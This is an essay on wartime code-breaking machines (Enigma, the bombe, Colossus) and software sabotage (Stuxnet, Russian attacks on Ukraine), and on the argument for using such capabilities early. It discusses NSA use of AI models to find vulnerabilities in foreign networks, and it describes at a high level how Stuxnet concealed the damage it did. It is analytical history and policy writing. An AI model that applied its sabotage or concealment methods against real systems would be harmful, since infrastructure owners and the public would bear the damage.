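# Code-breaking and sabotage machines in war, and the pressure to use them early

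## What these machines do and the argument for using them early

A code-breaking machine is a device or program that recovers enciphered messages, or the keys that protect them, without the owner's consent. A sabotage operation is a covert action that makes an opponent's equipment, software or infrastructure fail or give wrong results. British cryptanalysts used the bombe, an electromechanical code-breaking machine, against German military radio traffic from 1940. As of 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, is trying out commercial AI models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

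Machines of both kinds depend on secrecy more than tanks or ships do. A navy changes its cipher when it learns that an enemy is reading it, and a company repairs its software when it learns of a flaw. This fragility is the basis for the argument, called here the act-now argument, that a side whose machines work should use them before it loses the advantage.

### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a step-by-step procedure that turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. The key is the secret, usually a short number or string, that sender and receiver feed into the procedure. In one of the oldest ciphers, the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. With a key of 3, ATTACK AT DAWN becomes DWWDFN DW GDZQ, and anyone who knows the key can move the letters back. Strictly speaking, a code replaces whole words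 or phrases with groups of letters or digits from a codebook, but in ordinary usage "code-breaking" covers attacks on both codes and ciphers.

Cryptanalysis is the work of defeating a cipher "without an initial knowledge of the key", in the words of a glossary from NIST, the US government's standards institute. An analyst facing the letter-shifting cipher could try all 25 shifts and look for the one that yields English, or could count letters. E is the most common letter in English, so the most common letter in a long ciphertext probably stands for E. Counting fails in the example because statistical methods need a lot of text, and the twelve-letter message contains four As and no E. The easiest method is available to an analyst who already suspects that the message begins with ATTACK, who can find the key by comparing a single letter with its enciphered form.

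Modern ciphers resist all of this. A key of 128 bits, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Attackers therefore tend to look for a mistake in the program that carries out the cipher, or for a way into the device that stores the key, and for this they need much the same tools as saboteurs. A second definition of cryptanalysis in the NIST glossary includes the search for such implementation errors.

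### Spying and sabotage through software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A zero-day is a flaw the defender does not yet know about, named for the number of days the software's vendor has known of it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, used a slightly wider definition that includes any vulnerability without a public fix.

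Open Casebook's *Chapter 2*, part of a legal reader, lists three requirements for any operation against a computer: a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload (the instructions that run once the intruder is inside). An attacker who knows of a flaw in a power station's controller still can't exploit it without a way to reach the controller.

Espionage and sabotage share the first two requirements and differ in the payload. The US National Academies, in *Overview, Findings, and Recommendations* (2009), called the spying kind "cyberexploitation" and the damaging kind "cyberattack". A virus that searches a hard disk and sends certain files to the spy is an example of exploitation, while one that erases the disk is an attack. The spy needs the target to keep working, ideally without the user ever noticing the operation. The saboteur wants the system to be unavailable or untrustworthy, and a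 machine that keeps running but gives wrong results may serve that purpose better than one that stops.

This difference affects timing. A spy can draw on one secret for years, as long as nobody acts on the information in a way that lets the target guess its source. Sabotage tends to be noticed, because when the pumps stop, their owner looks for the cause. The damage may also be short-lived. Comparing cyberattack with physical attack, the National Academies judged that the direct effects of cyberattack are often highly reversible within a short time and usually less important than the indirect ones. For example, an engineer can restore an erased computer from a backup, but if that computer scheduled an air force's fuel deliveries, the more important effect is the sorties that did not fly during the repair.

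Owners who discover an intruder may not know whether it is there to spy or to attack. The same committee warned that a nation could mistake espionage for an attack, and that policy makers must consider this before ordering an intrusion meant only to collect information.

### In what sense the machines are intelligent

The older machines were not AI. People did the thinking beforehand, and the machines supplied speed, endurance or reach. The bombe carried out a fixed search, testing possible settings of the German Enigma cipher machine against text that an analyst had guessed. Colossus, the British electronic machine that followed, applied statistical tests to another German cipher. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, followed instructions its programmers had written in advance, including how to recognise its target.

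An AI agent, by contrast, is a program, usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal, picks a step, observes the result and picks the next step. It can work on networks its makers did not foresee. Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, is one of the current systems that can do such work. Defense One reported that Anthropic withheld its first version from public release out of concern that people would misuse its ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities.

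An agent may give a longer-lasting advantage than a machine built around one cipher or one model of controller. That machine becomes useless once the opponent replaces its target, whereas an agent may find another way in. But defenders can also run agents and repair the flaws they find, which could shorten the advantage. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

### The argument in five premises

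The act-now argument runs as follows.

1. The machines can give a real advantage in war.
2. The advantage perishes if unused.
3. The rival will catch up or overtake.
4. We can tell whose machines work and whose are held back.
5. The costs of early use, escalation above all, are bearable.

Conclusion: use them now.

A technical success does not establish Premise 1, which is about results in the war. A program may decrypt every message on a channel that carries nothing important, or produce decrypts that reach the commander after the battle.

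Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, and either can hold without the other. A vendor's routine upgrade can happen to remove the flaw an exploit relies on, even if the rival has built nothing. A state's best exploit can also stay secret and usable for a decade while the rival acquires better ones. There is at least some data on premise 2. The Intercept (2017) reported that RAND researchers found zero-days and their exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. The researchers found no pattern that separated the long-lived from the short-lived. So an owner in that period could expect years of use from an exploit but could not count on it. The figures predate AI models that search for flaws, which could well have shortened these lifetimes.

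Premise 4 concerns what one side can know about the other. A held-back machine performs below its potential because of faults, sabotage, scarce parts or imposed restrictions. In a mild example reported by Defense One, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, which later lifted the restrictions. A foreign observer who judged the agency's tools by their output in those weeks would have underrated them, and that output would have recovered as soon as officials settled the dispute. A lead over a held-back rival can therefore be much shorter than it looks, or illusory if the rival is hiding what it has.

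Escalation, in premise 5, means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It can be deliberate, inadvertent (an intended act crosses a line the actor did not see), or accidental (nobody intended the act). The misread intrusion that worried the National Academies would be inadvertent. Premise 5 also covers other harms, including loss of the secret and damage to bystanders who run the same software.

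### Three things "use them now" can mean

The conclusion that these machines should be used early is ambiguous. It could mean getting a machine to its operators quickly, using it in a war already under way, or starting a conflict in order to use it.

Official American documents of 2026 make a strong case for fielding AI quickly. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". That January, a strategy memorandum from the US Department of War (2026) had set a deadline of 30 days after public release for putting the latest models into use. In it, the Secretary of War wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins", which summarises premise 3. He also accepted a version of premise 5, ranking the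 risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as their operators intend. That judgement concerns faulty tools, and he did not weigh the risk of escalation. Although it does not propose a war, the strategy memorandum tells officials to approach such trade-offs as if the country were at war, which brings a wartime tolerance for risk into peacetime procurement.

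The case for fielding these tools also has support outside the administration. Defense One (2026) reported in May that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. Someone could agree with him and still oppose nearly every proposal to use the tools for sabotage.

Spying blurs the line between fielding and use. A sabotage tool can sit ready for years, but a code-breaking machine can start reading traffic the day its operators switch it on, in peacetime, without anyone calling it the start of a conflict. Reports on the NSA and the Mythos model show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an agency has moved from fielding to use. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the agency was using the model. The agency's purpose was unclear; most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems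 for weaknesses. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* then described offensive use. Current and former officials told the New York Times, in interviews that Defense One cited, that by August the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The evaluation of foreign weaknesses could be a trial, reconnaissance for espionage or preparation for sabotage. Kosiba did not say which models the agency uses.

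Starting a conflict is a much larger step. The literature on war distinguishes two motives for it: preventive action is attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while pre-emptive action is an attack launched because the rival seems about to attack. As a case for starting a conflict, the act-now argument is preventive because it relies on a window of opportunity, a period in which a state is stronger relative to a rival than it expects to be later.

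An invented case shows how much the three recommendations differ. Veska and Tarn are at peace but on bad terms. Veska has an exploit that would stop the pumps at Tarn's naval fuel depots, and it learns that Tarn will replace the pump controllers in twelve months. Premise 2 is therefore true. Suppose a war with Tarn would do Veska 100 units of harm, or 80 if the exploit works.

If the two states are already fighting, using the exploit within the year saves Veska 20 units. If they are at peace and the chance of war in the coming year is 1 per cent, having the exploit ready is worth 0.2 units on average (1 per cent of 20), and fielding makes sense if it costs less than that.

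Starting a war brings a certain loss of 80 units. Waiting brings an expected loss of 100 units multiplied by the probability that war comes anyway, leaving aside the small chance that it comes within the year. Attacking therefore loses less than waiting only if that probability exceeds 80 per cent. A Veskan government that puts it at 10 per cent would be accepting a certain loss of 80 to avoid an expected loss of 10. The exploit does have a deadline, but that falls far short of justifying the war.

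Premise 3 strengthens the case for attacking more. If Tarn is also building up its fleet, so that a later war would do Veska 150 units of harm, the threshold falls to 80/150, or about 53 per cent. Even then, Veska's leaders must believe that war is more likely than not. The calculation also leaves out escalation, which would raise the 80, and anything Veska might gain by winning. The political scientist Jack Levy proposed similar quantities in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). He tied the strength of the preventive motive to how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a future war is and what chance it thinks it has of winning.

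States that fear a rising rival also have options short of attack. According to an essay on Bismarck and preventive war in Military Strategy Magazine, a closing window gives leaders a strong incentive to act, but in most historical cases the declining state counterbalanced in some way, such as by buying weapons and conscripting soldiers. In the terms used here, counterbalancing is closer to fielding than to starting a war.

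## How code-breaking machines worked in the Second World War and what they changed

Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, provides the strongest historical case for premise 1, that the machines can give a real advantage in war. Its staff used machines against two German ciphers. The German army, air force and navy protected their Morse radio messages with Enigma. The high command used a teleprinter cipher, which the British called Tunny, for its links with army groups across Europe.

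### Enigma

The Enigma machine had a keyboard and a panel of 26 lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and three rotors to a reflector, then back through the rotors and plugboard by another route, and lit a lamp marked with the cipher letter. Each rotor was a wheel with 26 contacts on each side, connected by wires in a fixed, scrambled order. The right-hand rotor moved one place at every key press and the other two moved less often, like the wheels of a car's odometer. This changed the circuit with every letter, so counting the most common letters in the ciphertext no longer helped analysts.

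The reflector made the machine convenient, because a receiver whose machine had the same settings could type in the ciphertext and read the message off the lamps. It also weakened the cipher. The current always left the reflector on a different wire from the one it arrived on, so Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself.

Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, breaks down the number of possible settings. Army and air force operators chose three rotors out of five and placed them in order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities. They turned the rotors to one of 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. Cables on the plugboard then swapped ten pairs of letters and left six letters alone, and the number of ways to choose the pairs is

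26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250.

These multiply to about 1.59 × 10²⁰, the "159 quintillion" that the museum at Bletchley Park gives. Nearly all of that comes from the plugboard. The rotors alone have 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 settings, few enough for a machine to search if someone could find a way to ignore the plugboard.

### The Polish machine

Polish mathematicians were the first to break Enigma. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the NSA, Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors with equations and with documents that a German traitor had sold to French intelligence. German operators then enciphered the three-letter starting position of each message twice, and the repetition gave clues to the setting. Rejewski designed a machine called the bomba, in effect six linked Enigmas, that ran through the rotor positions. Together with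 a method based on perforated sheets, it found solutions in two hours or less through 1938.

Then the Germans issued two more rotors. Operators still used three at a time, but the possible orders rose from 6 to 60, so the Poles would have needed 60 linked Enigmas instead of 6. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, the Poles showed their methods to the British and French, who had not known that anyone was reading Enigma.

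This early history counts against a strong version of premise 1. Poland had the best Enigma code-breakers in the world, but they had lost much of their advantage before the war began, and it is hard to see how decrypts could have made up for the weakness of the Polish army.

### How a bombe found a setting

The mathematician Alan Turing, who joined Bletchley Park in September 1939, saw that the Germans could change their procedure for sending starting positions at any time. He therefore designed his machine, the bombe, to rely instead on a crib, a piece of plaintext that an analyst guessed was in the message. Many cribs came from routine messages. For example, German radio operators testing their equipment often began with DASXISTXEINXABSTIMMSPRUQ, "this is a tuning message", with X for a space.

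Carter describes a crib, taken from wartime training, that engineers used to demonstrate a rebuilt bombe. The crib is the guessed word WETTERVORHERSAGE ("weather forecast"), written here under the ciphertext in groups of four letters.

| Positions | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | SNMK | GGST | ZZUG | ARLV |
| Crib | WETT | ERVO | RHER | SAGE |

The analyst first had to decide where in the message the crib, or guessed word, stood. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so any position that puts a letter of the crib under the same letter in the ciphertext is wrong. Sale, in *Anoraks Corner*, calls this a "clash". Sliding the crib two places to the right puts its twelfth letter, R, under an R in the ciphertext, which rules out that position. Sliding it only one place produces no clash among the fifteen letters still under the ciphertext, but that position is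 also wrong.

A wrong pairing has about a 25/26 chance of avoiding a clash, so a wrong position for a 20-letter crib passes the test with probability (25/26)²⁰, or about 0.46. A 200-letter message has 181 places where such a crib could start, and about 82 of the 180 wrong ones would pass. Because the test alone leaves so many positions, analysts also needed to know the sender's habits, such as how a particular station began its weather reports.

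**Drawing the menu.** The analyst then drew a diagram called the menu, which joined each cipher letter to the crib letter below it. In the example, three of the sixteen pairs are not connected to the rest, and the other thirteen link twelve letters into one web. The loops in the menu are its useful features. G and R are paired at both positions 6 and 12, which makes a short loop. A longer one runs from G through R, A, S, V and E back to G.

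**Eliminating settings by contradiction.** The loops let codebreakers search the rotor settings without knowing the plugboard. Suppose the rotors are in a certain order and position, and the plugboard swaps G with A. At position 6 the rotors then receive A and turn it into, say, K (the rotor outputs here are invented). Since G and R encipher to each other at that position, the plugboard must swap R with K. The same two letters occur at position 12, so K goes into the rotors, which have moved on and now turn it into F. The plugboard must therefore swap G with F. But it cannot swap G with both A and F, so the guess that G goes with A is false at this rotor setting. Only 26 guesses about G are possible, and if all of them fail, the rotor setting is wrong, regardless of how the other letters are connected on the plugboard.

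Trying the 26 guesses one at a time at each of a million settings would have taken too long. *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*, a wartime document that historians later published (Turing, 1999), explains the shortcut. If the guess "G with A" leads to "G with F", the machine can treat "G with F" as a new guess and follow its consequences too. The deductions also work backwards, so everything that follows from a false guess is false.

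The bombe did this electrically and almost at once. Twenty-six wires stood for the 26 possible partners of G, and a current fed into one of them spread to the wires for every other partner that the first guess implied. At a wrong rotor setting, the current nearly always reached all 26 wires, and the drums that imitated the rotors moved to the next position. At the right setting, the wire for G's true partner had no connection to the other 25, so the current could not reach them all. The bombe stopped whenever at least one wire carried no current.

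The first version worked reliably only with menus that had at least three loops, which few messages provided. Another Bletchley mathematician, Gordon Welchman, noticed that if the plugboard turned G into A, it also turned A into G. He added a grid of wires, called the diagonal board, that applied this rule automatically to every pair of letters. This made menus with one loop, and sometimes with none, usable.

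Some of the bombe's stops happened by chance, so each stop had to be tested by hand. Turing gave the expected number of chance stops for each rotor order as 26^(4−c) × f, where c is the number of independent loops and f is a factor that shrinks as the menu includes more letters. The weather menu has two loops and twelve letters, for which his table gives f = 0.0018, so the expected number is 676 × 0.0018, or about 1.2. In the demonstration, with the rotor order already known, the bombe stopped twice, once falsely and once at the correct setting.

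Operators checked each stop on a separate machine by working out the plugboard partners of the other letters on the menu. The stop was false if two letters, such as A and V, both turned out to be partners of G. In the demonstration, the correct stop paired G with Q and led to seven more pairs. The crib letters left off the menu supplied the last two. Checking took so much labour that Turing thought it hardly feasible to run cribs that gave more than five stops per rotor order, since five stops for each of sixty orders would mean 300 to check.

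### Building enough of them

One bombe could not keep up with a cipher whose settings changed every day. According to Carter, a run took about 18 minutes and could test three rotor orders at once. Testing all sixty orders for a single crib therefore took up to six hours of running time, and Wilcox adds ten minutes between runs for changing the drums. Hundreds of machines were needed, although *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) reports that Turing was said to have boasted that ten would be enough to break Enigma and keep it broken.

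A prototype bombe arrived at Bletchley in the spring of 1940, and a version with the diagonal board followed in August. The British Tabulating Machine Company, a maker of punched-card equipment, at first needed six weeks to build each bombe and later finished one a week. Bletchley and its outstations had 16 machines at the end of 1941, 49 a year later and 192 at the end of 1944. The British total reached about 210, and nearly 1,700 women of the naval service were running them when the war in Europe ended. Carter writes that the operation broke some 4,000 messages a day at its peak.

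The agency mechanised without a plan. Smith (2014) argues in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* that it resisted mechanising and adopted machines piecemeal, when a crisis left it no choice.

The United States began producing bombes after the German navy made its Enigma harder to break. Wilcox's *The Secret of Adam and Eve* describes the first two US Navy bombes, which engineers were assembling in May 1943 at the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio. According to *US Naval Computing Machine Laboratory, 1942-1945*, an entry in the online engineering history ETHW, 600 Navy women and a large civilian workforce built the machines, and about 3,000 people operated them in Washington. The factory delivered about 120 bombes.

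The design of the bombe was only a small part of the advantage. A state with the same idea but without factories, operators and a steady supply of cribs would have read only a few messages, often too late.

### Tunny and Colossus

A teleprinter represents each character as five pulses, each on or off. The Tunny machine, made by the German firm Lorenz, enciphered a character by combining it with a key character, pulse by pulse. The result was "on" where the two pulses differed and "off" where they matched. With 1 for on and 0 for off, M is 00111 and N is 00110, so M combined with the key character N gives 00001, which is T. Combining T with N gives back M, so the receiver needed only a machine that produced the same key.

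Copeland's *Colossus* describes how the cipher machine made its key. The machine combined the output of five "chi" wheels with that of five "psi" wheels, and two more wheels controlled when the psi wheels moved. The chi wheels moved one step with every character. The psi wheels moved together or not at all, and whenever they stood still they contributed the same character again. The designers meant this irregular motion to strengthen the cipher, but it turned out to be the cipher's main weakness.

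British analysts worked out this structure without having seen the machine. In August 1941 a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice with the same key, abbreviating some words the second time. John Tiltman, an army cryptanalyst, combined the two ciphertexts, which cancelled the key, and spent ten days guessing words until he had separated the two versions. The mathematician William Tutte then deduced the arrangement of the wheels from the key Tiltman had recovered.

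Reading daily traffic also required the starting positions of the wheels, and Tutte found these by counting. His method takes the first two pulses of every character, combines them, and records whether the result changes from one character to the next. In the psi wheels' contribution it stayed the same about 70 per cent of the time, and in German plaintext about 60 per cent. If an analyst removes the correct chi contribution from the ciphertext, what remains is plaintext combined with psi. This shows "no change" when both parts stay the same or both change:

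0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

Copeland puts the figure at about 55 per cent in favourable cases, compared with about 50 per cent when the starting position is wrong.

In a long message, that small difference is enough to identify the right starting position. Over 10,000 characters, a wrong position scores about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, while the right one scores about 5,500. The method also breaks the search into parts. The five chi wheels have 22 million possible starting combinations, but analysts could find the positions of the first two, which have only 41 × 31 = 1,271 combinations, before moving on to the others.

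Trying all 1,271 starting positions on a message of 10,000 characters takes about 12.7 million comparisons. Max Newman, the mathematician who proposed doing the work by machine, once estimated that the calculation for a long message would take several hundred years by hand. His first machine ran two paper tapes side by side at up to 2,000 characters a second, but the tapes stretched and fell out of step.

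Colossus, designed by the telephone engineer Tommy Flowers, removed that problem by generating the wheel patterns electronically, with some 1,600 valves, so it needed only the message tape. At 5,000 characters a second, it could finish the 12.7 million comparisons in about 42 minutes. Later models reached 25,000 characters a second, cutting the time to under nine minutes. The first Colossus processed its first message on 5 February 1944, and ten were working when Germany surrendered. They produced counts rather than German text, and people still finished decrypting much of the traffic by hand.

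Historians disagree about how Colossus was developed. Copeland writes that Flowers built it on his own initiative despite scepticism at Bletchley. Haigh and Priestley find that managers at both Bletchley and the Post Office supported the work, and they stress what the Post Office's research station could already do before the war. If Haigh and Priestley are right, a rival that knew Tutte's method would still have found it hard to catch up without a laboratory that had years of experience in electronic switching.

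### The blackout of 1942

The best evidence of what code-breaking achieved comes from the Atlantic, where Britain depended on convoys of merchant ships. German submarines, or U-boats, waited in long patrol lines, reported any convoy by radio and gathered to attack it. If Bletchley read those messages in time, the Admiralty could steer convoys around the lines, but it had to follow rules meant to hide the source of its information.

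On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor. Haigh and Priestley estimate that this multiplied the work of finding a setting by about fifty. Bletchley could not read the traffic again until December, when it succeeded by using codebooks that a British boarding party had taken from a sinking U-boat in October. Faster machines did not end the blackout, because British work on them had stalled and the first American ones were not ready until 1943.

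The ten-month blackout is an imperfect test of whether decrypts saved ships, because several other things changed at the same time. If decrypts did save ships, losses should have risen during the blackout and fallen afterwards. Atlantic convoys did lose about three times as many ships in the second half of 1942 as in the second half of 1941.

After the United States entered the war in December 1941, the U-boats moved to the American coast, where merchant ships sailed alone and almost unprotected. Those ships would have been easy targets even if Bletchley had been reading the U-boats' messages. *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter of a British naval history, quotes a review in which Admiral Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, noted that losses there fell once the US Navy organised convoys. This happened in the middle of the code-breaking blackout.

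The U-boat fleet was also growing. *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (Behrens, 1954), a study for the US Navy, gives an average of 35 U-boats in the North Atlantic convoy area by December 1942 and 70 by March 1943. More boats would have sunk more ships even if Bletchley had read every signal. The blackout was only partial, because the British could still read the Enigma traffic of German vessels in European waters and learn something from the pattern of radio signals.

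The months after the blackout fit the simple story even less well. Behrens gives these figures for the North Atlantic in early 1943:

| Month | Ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 |

Allied shipping losses peaked in March, even though Bletchley had been reading U-boat messages again for three months. Delays in decryption were part of the reason. When thirteen U-boats attacked convoy ON 153 in December, very few of the relevant messages were available in time.

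German code-breakers were also reading the Allied convoy cipher. Behrens concluded from the captured war diary of the U-boat command that the code-breakers had only slight success between July and December 1942 and did much better from January to May 1943. If these dates are right, German code-breaking explains little of the rise in losses in late 1942, but it may have hidden much of the benefit when Bletchley began reading U-boat messages again.

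The causes of the U-boat campaign's collapse in May are easier to see. Of the 60 U-boats sunk in those four months, land-based aircraft accounted for 30, surface ships for 27 and carrier aircraft for 3. The German commander then withdrew his boats beyond the range of land-based aircraft. The escorts and aircraft may have learned where to look from decrypts, but sinking the U-boats also required enough ships and planes within reach.

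The clearest measurement is of German code-breaking. Behrens compared what the U-boat command knew about each convoy with what happened to it. He estimated that timely decrypts doubled the rate at which U-boats made contact with convoys and probably led to more than 60 extra sinkings. The table above adds up to 123 ships. His method is biased because he counted a convoy as compromised only if the diary mentioned the intelligence, and the diary did not record intelligence that the command had but did not use. His figures therefore better reflect the value of decrypts that commanders acted on than the value of all decrypts.

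Even so, this is good evidence for premise 1 at the level of operations. It also shows the limit of the premise, because the side with this advantage lost the campaign. The Allies changed the convoy cipher in June 1943. The U-boats did very badly when they returned in the autumn, losing seven boats in October for every merchant ship they sank. Better Allied defences also contributed to that result.

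### How much code-breaking shortened the war

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that code-breaking shortened the war by two to four years. The museum at Bletchley Park credits the bombes with saving millions of lives.

John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that grew out of Bletchley, thinks Bletchley's reputation is exaggerated. According to The National's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to Britain’s Second World War effort ‘overstated’*, he told the BBC that "Bletchley is not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". He judged German intelligence and code-breaking better than British in the early years of the war, and argued that a "cult of Bletchley" later helped to protect GCHQ when its future was in doubt. His view deserves some weight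 because he had access to the agency's files and reached a conclusion that does not flatter it. But his view does not strictly contradict Hinsley's, because code-breaking could have shortened the war without deciding who won.

Any figure in years depends on an account of what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to establish even for a single battle. In April 1943 Bletchley decrypted a Tunny message in which a German field marshal assessed the coming offensive at Kursk, on the eastern front. London sent Stalin a report based on it, and Copeland links that warning, more than two months before the attack, to the formidable Soviet defences that met the Germans in July. But the field marshal's message already describes strong Soviet forces around Kursk and a deep, well-developed defence zone, so the Soviets had begun to prepare before the British report reached them. The report may have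 confirmed their judgement or helped them place their reserves, but the outcome of the battle doesn't show how much difference it made.

The effect of code-breaking is harder to estimate for a whole war. Without decrypts, the Admiralty would probably have demanded more escorts and long-range aircraft sooner, which would have made up some of the loss. Hinsley's range also puts the end of the war in Europe between 1947 and 1949, but the United States had atomic bombs from the summer of 1945, so anyone who accepts the estimate has to explain why the bombs would not have ended the war earlier. The answer also depends on whether one imagines the war without Allied code-breaking alone or without German code-breaking as well. If neither side had read the other's signals, the Allies would have lost Bletchley's warnings, but the U-boats would also have lost the decrypts that doubled their contacts.

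This dispute need not undermine Premise 1, which is only that the advantage is real. But the case for using a machine early also depends on whether the advantage is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks. A government would have to estimate its size before the war, and historians with the archives of both sides still cannot agree on how large it was for Bletchley.

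## Sabotage by software and its limits in war

Premise 1 is harder to test for sabotage than for code-breaking, because the governments behind recent cyber operations have released few of their files. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 study of Russian operations in Ukraine, Maschmeyer counts an operation as strategically useful only if it measurably serves the attacker's political goals or shifts the balance of power.

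### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the best-known case of sabotage by software. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones, and its rotor may break if it runs at the wrong speed. *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) attributes the program to US and Israeli intelligence.

The control computers at the enrichment plant in Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the program had to get in some other way, such as on a memory stick. According to Softpedia's *Stuxnet Possibly Responsible for 1,000 Broken Centrifuges at Natanz*, it looked only for motor drives from two manufacturers and checked whether they ran at very high frequencies for long periods. Few machines other than enrichment centrifuges run this way. When it found a match, it altered the frequency converters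 that set the motors' speed, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges* explains. Meanwhile the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the staff had no reason to shut the machines down.

The evidence of damage is indirect. The Christian Science Monitor reported that international inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, and that by February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 of them (between 11 and 12 per cent) out of service. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that this model of centrifuge often broke, though not usually in such numbers, and treated Stuxnet as a possible cause. According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, the Iranian government later admitted that hostile software had created problems in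 a limited number of centrifuges.

Iran replaced the machines and was soon enriching more than before. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) puts output over the following year at about 150 kg of low-enriched uranium a month from 5,860 centrifuges, or about 26 kg a month per 1,000 centrifuges. At that rate, losing 1,000 centrifuges for six months would have reduced Iran's output by about 150 kg, or one month's production, and by less if some of them had been standing idle. The paper also found that Iran needed more centrifuges than a year earlier to make the same amount. Stuxnet may have contributed, but so may ordinary wear and poor manufacture.

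Analysts disagree about how much delay the attack caused. Iran Times reported that the institute where Albright and his colleagues worked had concluded that the attack slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. The institute added that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 such centrifuges. Iran had installed 9,000 and lost perhaps 1,000 in routine operation, so losing another 1,000 in the attack would leave it with enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more.

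Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found only circumstantial evidence that Stuxnet had any impact and argued that the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, she reasoned that it exposed weaknesses in the plant that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, while other governments relaxed because they believed the programme had suffered a setback. This argument assumes that Iran would not have found the weaknesses anyway, which is doubtful because the plant's centrifuges kept breaking. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. Stuxnet clearly didn't stop enrichment, but the stockpile figures don't show how much Iran would have produced without it.

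Explosives did more damage to the same programme. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion and fire at Natanz in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. But software offered concealment, since for months the Iranians did not know that anyone was attacking them.

### Speed, intensity and control

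Stuxnet took about five years to develop. Maschmeyer argues that this slowness is one side of a trade-off that limits all sabotage by hacking. A bomb contains its own explosive, but a hacker has to cause damage through a machine that someone else designed, owns and can repair. The hacker must find a flaw in the machine, learn how it works and stay hidden until the attack.

The work required for sabotage by software limits its speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control is the attacker's hold over both the target system and the effects that follow.

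Maschmeyer calls the result a trilemma because improving one of the three tends to worsen the others, and at most two can be high at once. Attackers in a hurry study the system less, so they make more mistakes. Attackers who want to hit more targets must break into more systems, which raises the risk that an owner will notice. Limiting the damage to the intended victims takes extra preparation and usually means choosing fewer of them.

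Stuxnet's makers gave up speed to get physical damage at one plant, Natanz, but they still lost some control of the program. It spread far beyond the plant, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010. A government facing a crisis next week cannot use an operation like this unless it started preparing years earlier.

### Ukraine from 2014 to 2017

Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine, which Russia was fighting through proxies in the east. Researchers attribute four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. He chose Ukraine because hacking should have been unusually easy there. The attackers knew the language, much of the industrial equipment was Russian, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions.

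| Operation | Preparation | Main effect | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Power grid, Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | One substation off for 75 minutes | The part meant to damage equipment failed |
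| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted | Too small to matter |

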